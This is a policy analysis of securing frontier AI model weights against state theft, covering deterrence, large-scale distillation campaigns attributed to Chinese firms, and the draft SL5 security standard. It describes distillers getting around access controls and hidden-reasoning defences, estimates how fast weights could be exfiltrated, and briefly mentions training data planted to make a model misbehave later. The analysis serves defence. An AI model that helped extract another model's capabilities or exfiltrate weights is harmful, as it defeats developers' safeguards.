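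The owner can help with part of this by training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, as Banerjee suggests. If a suspicious model appeared online, the owner could enter the phrase to check whether the model was its own. The test would not identify the thief, and it would be useless against a spy agency that kept its copy on its own machines. In that case the chance of a penalty depends largely on the developer's logs and on American intelligence, so a developer that cuts spending on monitoring weakens both its own defences and the government's threat of a penalty.

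The workshop participants who scored the proposals in *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance. The strategy would have a detailed, largely classified internal part to guide officials and a short public part to influence foreign governments. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Deterrence is not one of them, so the company's conflict of interest casts less doubt on this result than on the high rank of red-teaming. But deterrence did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that also reflects how difficult a proposal is to carry out and how much others are already doing.

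The paper's expert authors wrote its explanation of why deterrence matters, which may not match every participant's reasons for the score. They argue that frontier models could become strategically important while remaining in private hands, and that the United States has never made clear what it would do if another state stole one. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the risk of stealing one was acceptable. If Washington then responded harshly, it would face a confrontation that a warning might have prevented. Gekker and colleagues also think a deterrence strategy is feasible now, because it requires policy work and coordination between agencies but no new technology. No office is currently responsible for producing one.

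They want responses to vary with the seriousness of the attack, so that stealing weights and sabotaging a data centre do not automatically lead to the same penalty. They also want officials to keep some discretion, because a rigid public promise could force the government either to escalate when it did not want to or to back down and lose credibility. Declaring model weights a strategic asset might also draw attention to how valuable they are and how poorly developers guard them. A state that had not yet made them a priority could then try to steal them before security improved.

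## Whether copying through paid access makes theft unnecessary

A company or state that can distil a frontier model through paid access has less to gain from stealing the weights. If distillation copied everything of value, guarding the weights would achieve little.

American officials and developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. Even if the accusations are true, those companies could still want the weights, because distillation copies only part of a model's ability and works only on models that outsiders can query.

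### What distillation transfers and what it needs

If a stronger model (the teacher) answers a question x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the distiller adjusts the weaker model (the student) to reduce this sum:

−[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

P is the probability that the student assigns to each token in the teacher's answer. The sum is zero if every probability is 1, and it grows as the probabilities fall. After training on many answers, the student solves more problems of the kinds the distiller asked about. It improves much less on other tasks, and it can copy the teacher's reasoning only if the answers include it.

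Reasoning is especially valuable because it is expensive to produce. American developers now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts hard problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A distiller can copy the successful solutions without paying for the computing used on failed attempts.

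Distillation can produce large gains in a narrow field. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Some projects use far fewer examples. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. That case comes from Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Reuters concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

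Copying a frontier model's general ability takes far more answers, though they may still be cheap. A distiller that collected 150 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, would get 300 billion tokens of training text for $7.5 million, a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model.

But the distiller also needs a good student model. If the student's initial training used 15 trillion tokens, the distilled text would add only 2% more. The distiller would have to pay for that initial training itself or start from an open-weight model, and either way it would need chips to train the student on the distilled text.

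### The campaigns and the evidence for them

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Around the same time, Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. OpenAI had already complained about DeepSeek to a House committee, according to Gizmodo.

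Anthropic made much larger claims in its September threat report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these figures for four of the companies it accused:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
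| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June to July |

Anthropic can accurately count the requests to its own models. Establishing who sent them is harder, and outsiders cannot check the account data Anthropic used. The company also has a commercial interest in restricting these competitors. The totals also do not show how much text became training data, since Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal training systems.

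On 8 September 2026, the US government added its own accusations in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that, since at least late 2024, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

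The agencies said Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. They also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

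However, the agencies published no account records, traffic data or comparisons between models to support their conclusions about DeepSeek and Moonshot. One of their lists also appears to contain an error. The agencies include GPT-5 among the twelve American models they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later update, but not for the original R1.

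The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their joint report on 20 November. Their seven-month investigation drew on classified briefings and on documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Those companies could explain why they use Chinese models but had no special knowledge of how Chinese developers trained them. The House Homeland Security Committee also relied on the agencies' advisory, so its public findings on distillation are only partly independent of the agencies' findings. The report adds that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* identifies these firms as data-labelling companies. Controls on access to Claude or GPT would not stop those companies' sales.

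China's Commerce Ministry responded to the advisory the next day, saying the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and accused Washington of a double standard because American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

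The ministry's objection about evidence is fair as far as public evidence goes, but its defence of distillation does not answer the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials seem to have been less dismissive in private. Reuters reported that in July they told US officials they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitments.

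Researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and other organisations have published a test that doesn't rely on claims by developers or governments. They put 90 questions to several models and found that, on some questions, Kimi K3's reasoning closely resembled that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model did not show the same similarity to Claude. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". The resemblance could have arisen indirectly, for example through training on Claude's answers posted online.

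The evidence makes large-scale distillation very likely, especially of Claude, but does not show how much it improved the Chinese models.

### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

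Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why the question is hard to settle. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, argues that Moonshot did not have time to build such a strong model by distilling Fable, which became publicly available on 1 July, about two weeks before K3's release. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks distillation matters less as models become more complex, because the best results now require very large-scale reinforcement learning. Both comments appear in Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian account of TechCrunch's reporting.

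Hancock's argument is strong against the claim that distilling Fable explains K3's performance. It does not rule out a large contribution from older models, and the agencies list Claude versions as far back as Sonnet 3.7 among those Moonshot distilled. Lambert's argument is also consistent with distillation helping, since a student model that has already learned from a teacher's solutions may need less reinforcement learning of its own.

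According to Hindustan Times, researchers estimate that Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. If he is right, distillation saves Chinese developers several months but does not account for most of their ability.

Some Chinese developers doubt that distillation is worth relying on. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff in July that the company would not use it to improve its models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap with the leaders but would make it hard to overtake them. Zhang accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. ByteDance's other revenue lets it wait, but a start-up that sells only AI models may be unable to.

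### Theft and distillation compared

| | Stealing the weights | Distilling through paid access |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The whole model, including abilities nobody has tested | Selected skills, usually in a weaker model |
| Speed | Usable once the thief has the hardware and software to run it | Takes time to collect answers and train the student |
| Cost | Up to $10 million for an OC4 attack and $1 billion for an OC5 attack, plus chips to run the model | Perhaps millions of dollars for the answers, plus a capable student and chips to train it |
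| Detectability | One copying operation, possibly invisible afterwards | Millions of requests on the developer's own servers |
| Legal exposure | Criminal charges for theft of trade secrets and computer intrusion | Mainly breach of contract, with sanctions possible |

For a company that wants to sell a cheap and capable model, distillation is usually a better choice than theft. It costs less than a serious attack, and the company can release the result under its own name. Khaleej Times notes that distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models. A company that breaks those terms may lose its accounts, but its engineers are unlikely to be arrested.

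That legal advantage could shrink. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes a draft of the bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctioning them. Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. But such a law would do little to deter a foreign company with no American business.

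A state can also meet some of its needs through distillation. According to Business Today's *Chinese defence AI reportedly trained using OpenAI, Anthropic outputs*, Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, reviewed more than 60 papers in which researchers linked to the Chinese military reportedly distilled Western models. The resulting systems could help operate drones or monitor social media. A smaller model that does one such job well may be more useful to an army than a frontier model that needs a data centre.

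Distillation is a poor substitute for theft when a state wants the full ability of the best model, particularly for finding new software flaws. The developer can see the state's questions and may refuse to answer them, whereas the state could use a stolen model in private. An outsider also cannot distil an unreleased model. Distillation therefore probably reduces the commercial motive for theft more than the intelligence motive.

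### How long secrecy buys an advantage

A thief's gain also depends on how soon it could download a comparable model for free. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. On that estimate, a thief that copied a closed model on its release date would have a lead of about four months over the best free alternative. Copying the model two months before release would extend the lead to about six months, and copying it two months after release would reduce the lead to about two.

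A four-month lead that starts out worth $500 million a month, the figure used earlier, and shrinks steadily to nothing is worth $1 billion in total (½ × 4 × $500 million). If ending distillation doubled the lead to eight months, the same theft would be worth $2 billion. This is consistent with Anthropic's expectation that defences against distillation will make theft more attractive.

Other estimates of the lag are similar but measure different things. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cited a January finding by Epoch that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That figure covers a longer period and compares countries instead of open and closed models, so the difference between the two estimates does not show that the lag fell by three months in early 2026. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI scholar Zilan Qian notes that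 evaluations over the past year consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, even while people described China as catching up.

An average can also hide differences between abilities. The House committees say that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, but the case matters because Anthropic had restricted access to the model as well as guarding its weights. For this one ability, the two precautions together seem to have preserved a lead of about five months.

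A five-month lead can still be very valuable. Software companies with early access to a model can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. The short lag is a stronger argument against paying to keep an old model secret for years than against protecting a new one.

### Controls on customer access

Developers can make distillation harder by controlling who uses their models and what they receive from them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not authorise access from China, and the agencies advise developers to verify customers' identities more strictly. A regional ban works only if the developer knows where its customers are, and resellers make that hard to know.

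Monitoring usage can catch some customers who get past identity checks. The agencies' warning signs include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If all the accounts were active, each sent an average of one request about every 100 seconds around the clock, which few individual customers would do.

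But monitoring can flag innocent customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a test flags 99% of distillers and 1% of everyone else. Of one million accounts, it would flag 990 distillers and 9,990 other customers. A developer that suspended every flagged account would lose about ten honest customers for each distiller it stopped.

The agencies suggest milder responses, such as varying the answers to suspected distillers or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. This makes the data they collect less useful for training, but an honest customer suspected by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic has already had to reverse one such policy after researchers criticised it.

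Developers can also hide the model's reasoning and show only the final answer. This removes some of the most useful training material, but makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached its answer. Hidden reasoning can still be exposed. The researchers who tested Kimi K3 found a way to recover it, though the companies have since moved to block that method.

The strictest control is to offer the most capable models only to customers the developer has vetted. Some evidence suggests that tighter protection deters distillers. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities, found its defences too hard to overcome and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Zhipu still obtained useful data, but from a less capable model.

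Anthropic says its recent measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it warns that the effect may not last. These measures include charging for requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive. A cut of that size would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 million and 15 million. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used in its mathematics experiment, so a distiller with a narrow aim might still get enough.

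Account controls also don't affect data that a distiller buys from somebody else. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations from legitimate accounts.

### What the controls cost the developer

A developer has a commercial reason to stop customers from using its model to build a cheaper competitor. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures may cost it about 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests that it takes this risk seriously. For the developer in the earlier example, with revenue of $3 billion a month, the same share would be $150–210 million a month.

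Most of the lost revenue probably comes from customers who are not distillers but whom the controls exclude or put off. At the prices assumed above, 150 million answers cost only $7.5 million, so distillers' payments would be a small part of the total unless their requests were much longer.

Controls that cost 5–7% of revenue pay for themselves only if they keep at least that share of customers from moving to distilled rivals, assuming every customer is equally profitable. A developer that expects to lose fewer customers than this would earn more by tolerating distillation. It might still impose the controls to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but much of that benefit would go to other people, as it does with weight security.

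Privacy concerns also constrain efforts to police paid access. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed hidden code that tracked the locations of people using its Claude Code programming tool after critics said it invaded everyone's privacy. Thorbecke also cites Qian's view that claims about grey-market accounts are probably overblown, since many belong to students, professors and others in China who want to use the best tools. Stricter identity checks would shut these people out and require every other customer to hand over more personal data.

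Developers can share some of the burden of countering distillation by pooling information. A distiller that divides its requests among several companies may look unremarkable to each of them, so in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began exchanging information to detect distillation. The White House plans to tell developers about foreign campaigns and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. Sharing information helps all three companies against distillers without any of them giving up an advantage over the others.

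Competition law limits how far this cooperation can go. Competitors can usually exchange technical signs of an attack, but agreeing which customers to refuse or what terms to offer them could be an illegal restraint of trade. The risk is greater because the line between a distiller and an ordinary competitor is unclear. Elon Musk has testified that distillation is standard practice among AI companies. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, it pointed out that Musk had admitted using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. If the largest developers jointly refused to serve anyone who might train a competing model, they could keep out American start-ups as well as Chinese distillers.

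## What it takes to keep weights from a state, and what that costs

A state that wants the full ability of a frontier model, or a model its developer has never released, still has to steal the weights. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. A company at SL3 would need years to reach that point, and much of the work is in construction, chip design and staffing rather than software.

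*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a partial plan for keeping weights from a state, covering the measures that a developer would have to start on first. It is a preliminary draft from a task force that Thiergart co-leads at the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. By March 2026 about 100 people were working on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and staff from data-centre companies. Contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

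### What the SL5 standard covers

The draft is based on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that many high-security organisations already use. It is an overlay, which keeps each control's original text and adds what SL5 requires. For example, one NIST control requires two people to authorise certain actions but lets the organisation choose which ones. The overlay adds that developers should concentrate on operations involving the weights or the cryptographic keys that protect them.

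The overlay has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. It leaves out most of what SL5 would need, because Thiergart and colleagues chose only measures that take years to prepare. For example, a developer cannot easily add electromagnetic shielding to a finished building. It also has to ask chip makers for security features before they finish a design, and needs time to set up a vetting organisation and screen its staff. Later versions will cover the remaining controls, starting from the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold classified information.

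The task force wants developers to finish the slow preparations for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could then activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page about the project, gives three to six months. The task force does not want every developer to work at SL5 now. Until a developer activates SL5, its researchers could work much as they do today, and it would bear the cost of preparing but avoid most of the delay.

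### Fewer people, and two of them for every operation

SL3 already requires a company to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that researchers at some developers still kept weights on their own computers, including laptops, so those developers had not completed even this first step.

At SL5, a developer assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level, called custodians, may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve any operation on the weights. The developer can enforce this rule cryptographically by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

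Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of working for a foreign intelligence service. If 200 people can each copy the weights alone, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them is a spy. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. If copying requires two of those 20 to cooperate, the service needs at least two spies among them, and the chance of that is 1.7%.

These figures depend on the assumption that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's. A state that finds out who the custodians are could focus on recruiting or threatening them, which would raise the risk for all 20 at once. NIST suggests rotating the pairs, so that two corrupt employees cannot count on working together. An honest colleague can also approve a harmful request without understanding it, so the rule works only if the second person has the time and knowledge to check it.

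Vetting is meant to keep the 1% low. An ordinary commercial check covers criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues say it would not reveal debts that make someone easy to blackmail or suspicious contacts with foreign intelligence. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get IT jobs at American companies. Under the SL5 standard, all employees would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and the company would repeat its checks every 13 to 18 months. Employees at the third level and above would also report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work. At the top two levels, the company would interview employees and their references.

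These rules would make hiring harder. Custodians would have to accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company, and a researcher with offers from several developers might choose one that asks fewer questions. Frontier developers also employ many technical staff who are not US citizens, some in positions that Thiergart thinks no one else could fill. The standard does not exclude them, but it does not yet have a way to screen people with long histories abroad as thoroughly as others. It also lists California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and Illinois as states whose laws may restrict how closely employers can monitor their staff.

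Even a thorough private investigation is limited to the sources a company can legally use. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. Two-person approval is partly meant to make up for the limits of these investigations.

### Isolated networks

At SL5, a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. This network contains smaller isolated areas, called weight enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that work on them directly. Other machines on the network can send requests to a model in an enclave and receive its answers, but cannot read its weights.

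The machines in an enclave run only programs that the developer has tested and digitally signed. Researchers are not allowed to write and run code interactively there. A researcher who would normally change a line and rerun a test within minutes would have to wait for the developer to test and sign the new version.

The standard limits this burden by keeping most research outside the enclaves. In the rest of the isolated network, people and AI models can run experiments with unreviewed code on confined machines. The rules are hardest on work that needs the weights themselves, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Some of this work is safety research, and the worry that strict security would slow safety research applies especially to it.

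Isolation also makes it harder to train one model at several sites. Each enclave must be in a single building, and a developer may not link two enclaves directly by network, so it has to carry large transfers between them on encrypted disks. Data centres that train a model together normally exchange updates constantly, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under this rule. They speculate that the sites could instead train separately and exchange updates by disk once a day.

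### A limit on outgoing data

Answers still have to leave the enclave, and a thief could try to send the weights out the same way. SL4 and SL5 therefore limit the outgoing connection with hardware that cannot carry more than a set amount of data, whatever commands an intruder gives.

If a developer limits outgoing data to 20 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy out two terabytes of weights (2,000 ÷ 20). Suppose the developer's monitoring has a 3% chance of detecting the transfer each day. The thief then has only about a 5% chance of finishing undetected (0.97¹⁰⁰). Without the limit, the transfer could finish in a few hours, before the monitoring had much chance to detect it. Compression research, such as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), shortens these estimates because smaller files take less time to transfer, so a developer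 should leave a wide margin when it sets the limit.

The same limit restricts how many answers the model can send its users. At about four bytes per token, an answer of 2,000 tokens is eight kilobytes, so a limit of 20 gigabytes a day allows 2.5 million answers. That is plenty for a company's own researchers. But a service that gives customers 500 million answers a day would need to send four terabytes, and with a limit that high, someone could copy out the weights in half a day.

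Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a developer needs other controls if they are not. They also suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If reasoning makes up 90% of the text, the 20 gigabytes would carry 25 million answers, which is still far too few for a mass-market product.

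Customers cannot reach a network that has no outside connections. In 2025 Thiergart called it an open question whether a developer could serve customers at SL5. The draft standard covers training, research and internal use, and its main example is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company might gain more from using its best model than from selling access to it.

SL5 would therefore suit a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company uses internally and does not plan to release. The developer could keep selling less sensitive models from ordinary data centres. If it later decided to sell the protected model, it would have to copy the weights to less secure machines, and SL5 would have protected the developer's lead only until then.

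### Chips that hide the weights

In an ordinary AI server, a general-purpose processor called the host controls the specialised chips that run the model. An intruder who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from those chips' memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the weights encrypted until they reach the chip. The chip decrypts them internally and encrypts any data again before the host can access it.

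The developer first verifies that the chip is genuine, a step called attestation. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the hardware. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it is running and signs the result with a protected key. The developer's systems check the signature and send the weights only if the chip is authentic and its software is approved.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell processors with such features, and Amazon offers them through its cloud, but these products do not meet the SL5 standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection depends partly on a secure area in the host's processor, whereas the standard requires the AI chip to protect itself even if an intruder controls the host. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop, although a state might carry one out through an agent inside the data centre.

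Current chips also cannot stop an intruder from combining individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks data. *Ascend-CC*, a research design from 2024, has the chip check that operations run in an approved order. Developers could instead allow only larger blocks of code that they have verified in advance, which would be more complicated for them but would not require new chips. Either method would leave researchers less free to try new things on the hardware.

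Confidential computing also makes it harder to find faults or investigate a break-in if engineers cannot look inside the protected area. Gekker and colleagues report that companies lack good data on how much it slows different models down. They also report that most work so far concerns running models rather than training them, and that there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products.

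But customers want this measure more than most of the others. Organisations in regulated industries often want proof that neither the AI company nor the cloud provider can read their data, which attestation can provide. It could also let a developer run a closed model on a customer's own machines without giving the customer the weights. OpenAI is working on such systems with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. A developer can recover some of the cost of this part of SL5 through sales, so the argument that companies will not pay for benefits that go to others applies less here.

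A more ambitious proposal is a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device like those that guard the most valuable cryptographic keys, which would hold the weights permanently. In *AI Security Priorities*, workshop participants ranked it eighth in importance, but it did not make their top ten for cost-effectiveness. Because a frontier model is spread over many chips, a developer would also have to protect every connection between them. The standard requires chips to encrypt that traffic and to resist tampering, and suggests that they could erase their secrets if someone tries to open them.

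### Buildings and suppliers

SL5 requires the whole isolated network to be inside secure areas, because a limit on network traffic does not stop someone from walking out with a disk. These areas are built to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle their most sensitive secrets. They normally have no windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which prevents anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing are forbidden.

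The buildings also have to contain radio signals, because a skilled attacker can recover data from the faint emissions that electronic equipment gives off. For machines that process the weights, the standard requires racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether every rack needs that much shielding when the building is also shielded, which could make a large difference to the price.

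Thiergart expects that it would be extremely hard to persuade frontier researchers to "move to the desert" to work beside a remote data centre. The standard would let them work from secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, which would need the same kind of construction as the data centre. Encrypted links would connect the offices to the data centre, and each link would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. It is still uncertain whether two devices are enough to protect a long-distance link from a state.

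Because equipment could be compromised before it arrives, the developer would keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. It would also test a sample of its AI chips to confirm that their security features work.

Testing a sample of chips is a good way to find widespread faults but can easily miss a few altered chips. If 1% of a large delivery is faulty, a test of 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If a state has altered only ten chips out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of finding one, assuming the test can recognise the alteration. Buying from several manufacturers makes an attack harder, but few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so developers have little choice. A US government programme certifies trusted chip factories, but private companies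 can use it only for government contracts.

Software is an even larger problem. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, more than anyone could check by hand. The SL5 approach is to put as little of it as possible in the enclaves. Nevo also wants more research on formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) and on tools that automatically rewrite old programs in safer languages. Thiergart thinks developers need to radically simplify their systems. That could eventually help researchers too, but they would lose many familiar tools during the change.

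Training data, the last kind of supply, could contain text that somebody planted to make a model misbehave later. The standard therefore requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until automated filters have cleared it. People then review whatever the filters flag, or a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing filter is reliable against a sophisticated attacker, so screening would delay developers' work without fully protecting them.

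### How long it would take and what it would cost

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gekker and colleagues (2026) | SL5 takes at least five years and needs government help | The authors' judgment, with no published calculation |
| Thiergart and colleagues (2026) | Preparations finished by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to activate | A target, based on nine months of workshops and research |
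| Nevo | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres | A rough figure with no breakdown |
| Jeffrey Ladish (2024) | About a third of an AI company's budget | A guess by a former part-time member of Anthropic's security team |
| Holden Karnofsky (2026) | No plausible way to stop state-backed attackers within two years without pausing development or heavily restricting models | An Anthropic employee's personal view |

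Five years from early 2026 is 2031, two or three years after the task force's date. The dates differ partly because the task force set a goal, while Gekker and colleagues predicted how long the work would take. The task force also wants developers to be ready for SL5, which requires less than running at SL5 every day. Even so, they can't both be right about how quickly a developer could reach SL5 if it wanted to.

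The five-year estimate comes from the part of *AI Security Priorities* that argues for partnerships between companies and government. Those partnerships could bring Irregular business, and a long timetable supports the case for public money. The task force has a reason to favor a short one, since developers are less likely to join a project they expect to finish too late. The two groups also overlap, as Gil Gekker and Omer Nevo of Irregular both contributed to the SL5 standard. Large building projects finish late more often than early, so 2028 looks optimistic.

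The cost estimates are even rougher. If Nevo's data centres cost $30 billion in all, much of that would probably pay for chips, power and buildings that developers need anyway. If security accounts for a fifth of the price, the extra cost is $6 billion. In the earlier example, a theft with a 30% probability would cost everyone together $20 billion, so removing the entire risk would also be worth $6 billion. That benefit from protecting a single model would not justify the full $30 billion, but it would cover the extra cost of security, and each later model would add to it.

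This calculation leaves out the cost of slower research, which may be the largest. No one has measured it, because no developer has worked at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure, though they ask companies for evidence on how to make the rules more practical.

### What exists and what is still research

| Measure | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | Anthropic already requires it for access to weights | A defence against two compromised people working together |
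| Limits on outgoing data | Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth | A limit that protects the weights of a model with millions of customers |
| Secure buildings | Government rooms built to the same rules | A frontier AI data centre built that way |
| Confidential computing | Chips and cloud services on sale | Chips that resist physical attack and do not rely on the host |
| Secure weight module | Similar devices for cryptographic keys | A version for terabytes of weights |
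| Staff vetting | Commercial checks and a detailed private scheme | Evidence that private checks can find a state's agents |
| Screening of training data | Automated filters and human review | Filters that work against sophisticated attackers |

Some of the missing pieces matter less for preventing theft than others. Better data filters would mainly prevent sabotage, although a sabotaged model might also help an attacker get data out. The standard allows a developer to choose a smaller set of building rules if it is worried only about losing weights and keys. Keeping a state from copying one unreleased model is therefore easier than protecting a whole company from espionage and sabotage.

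Chips that resist physical attack matter more, because until they exist a developer has to rely on its buildings and staff to keep attackers away from the machines. Private vetting of those staff is one of the weakest parts of the plan, and a state that recruited two custodians might defeat several protections at once.

Today's frontier developers cannot stop a state from stealing their weights, but there is less reason to think that no developer ever could. Most of the measures in the standard use known methods, and the limit on outgoing data can delay even an undetected intruder. However, nobody has built a complete SL5 site and had skilled attackers test it, so the evidence that the measures would work together is mostly expert judgment.

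Protection can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails, because a developer can deter some states by making an attack cost more than they are likely to gain from it. A state that valued the model at tens of billions of dollars would still try to steal its weights.

The risk that SL5 will come too late is a stronger objection than the claim that it is impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the present course, AI systems will probably be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. OpenAI has said it expects to have an automated researcher by 2028. If these forecasts are right, the models that most need this protection may arrive before it does, as Karnofsky fears.

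Activation also takes six months, and Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones. A developer that waited until a model was finished could therefore spend its whole lead preparing to protect it. To avoid this, it would have to decide during training, before it knew exactly what the model could do.

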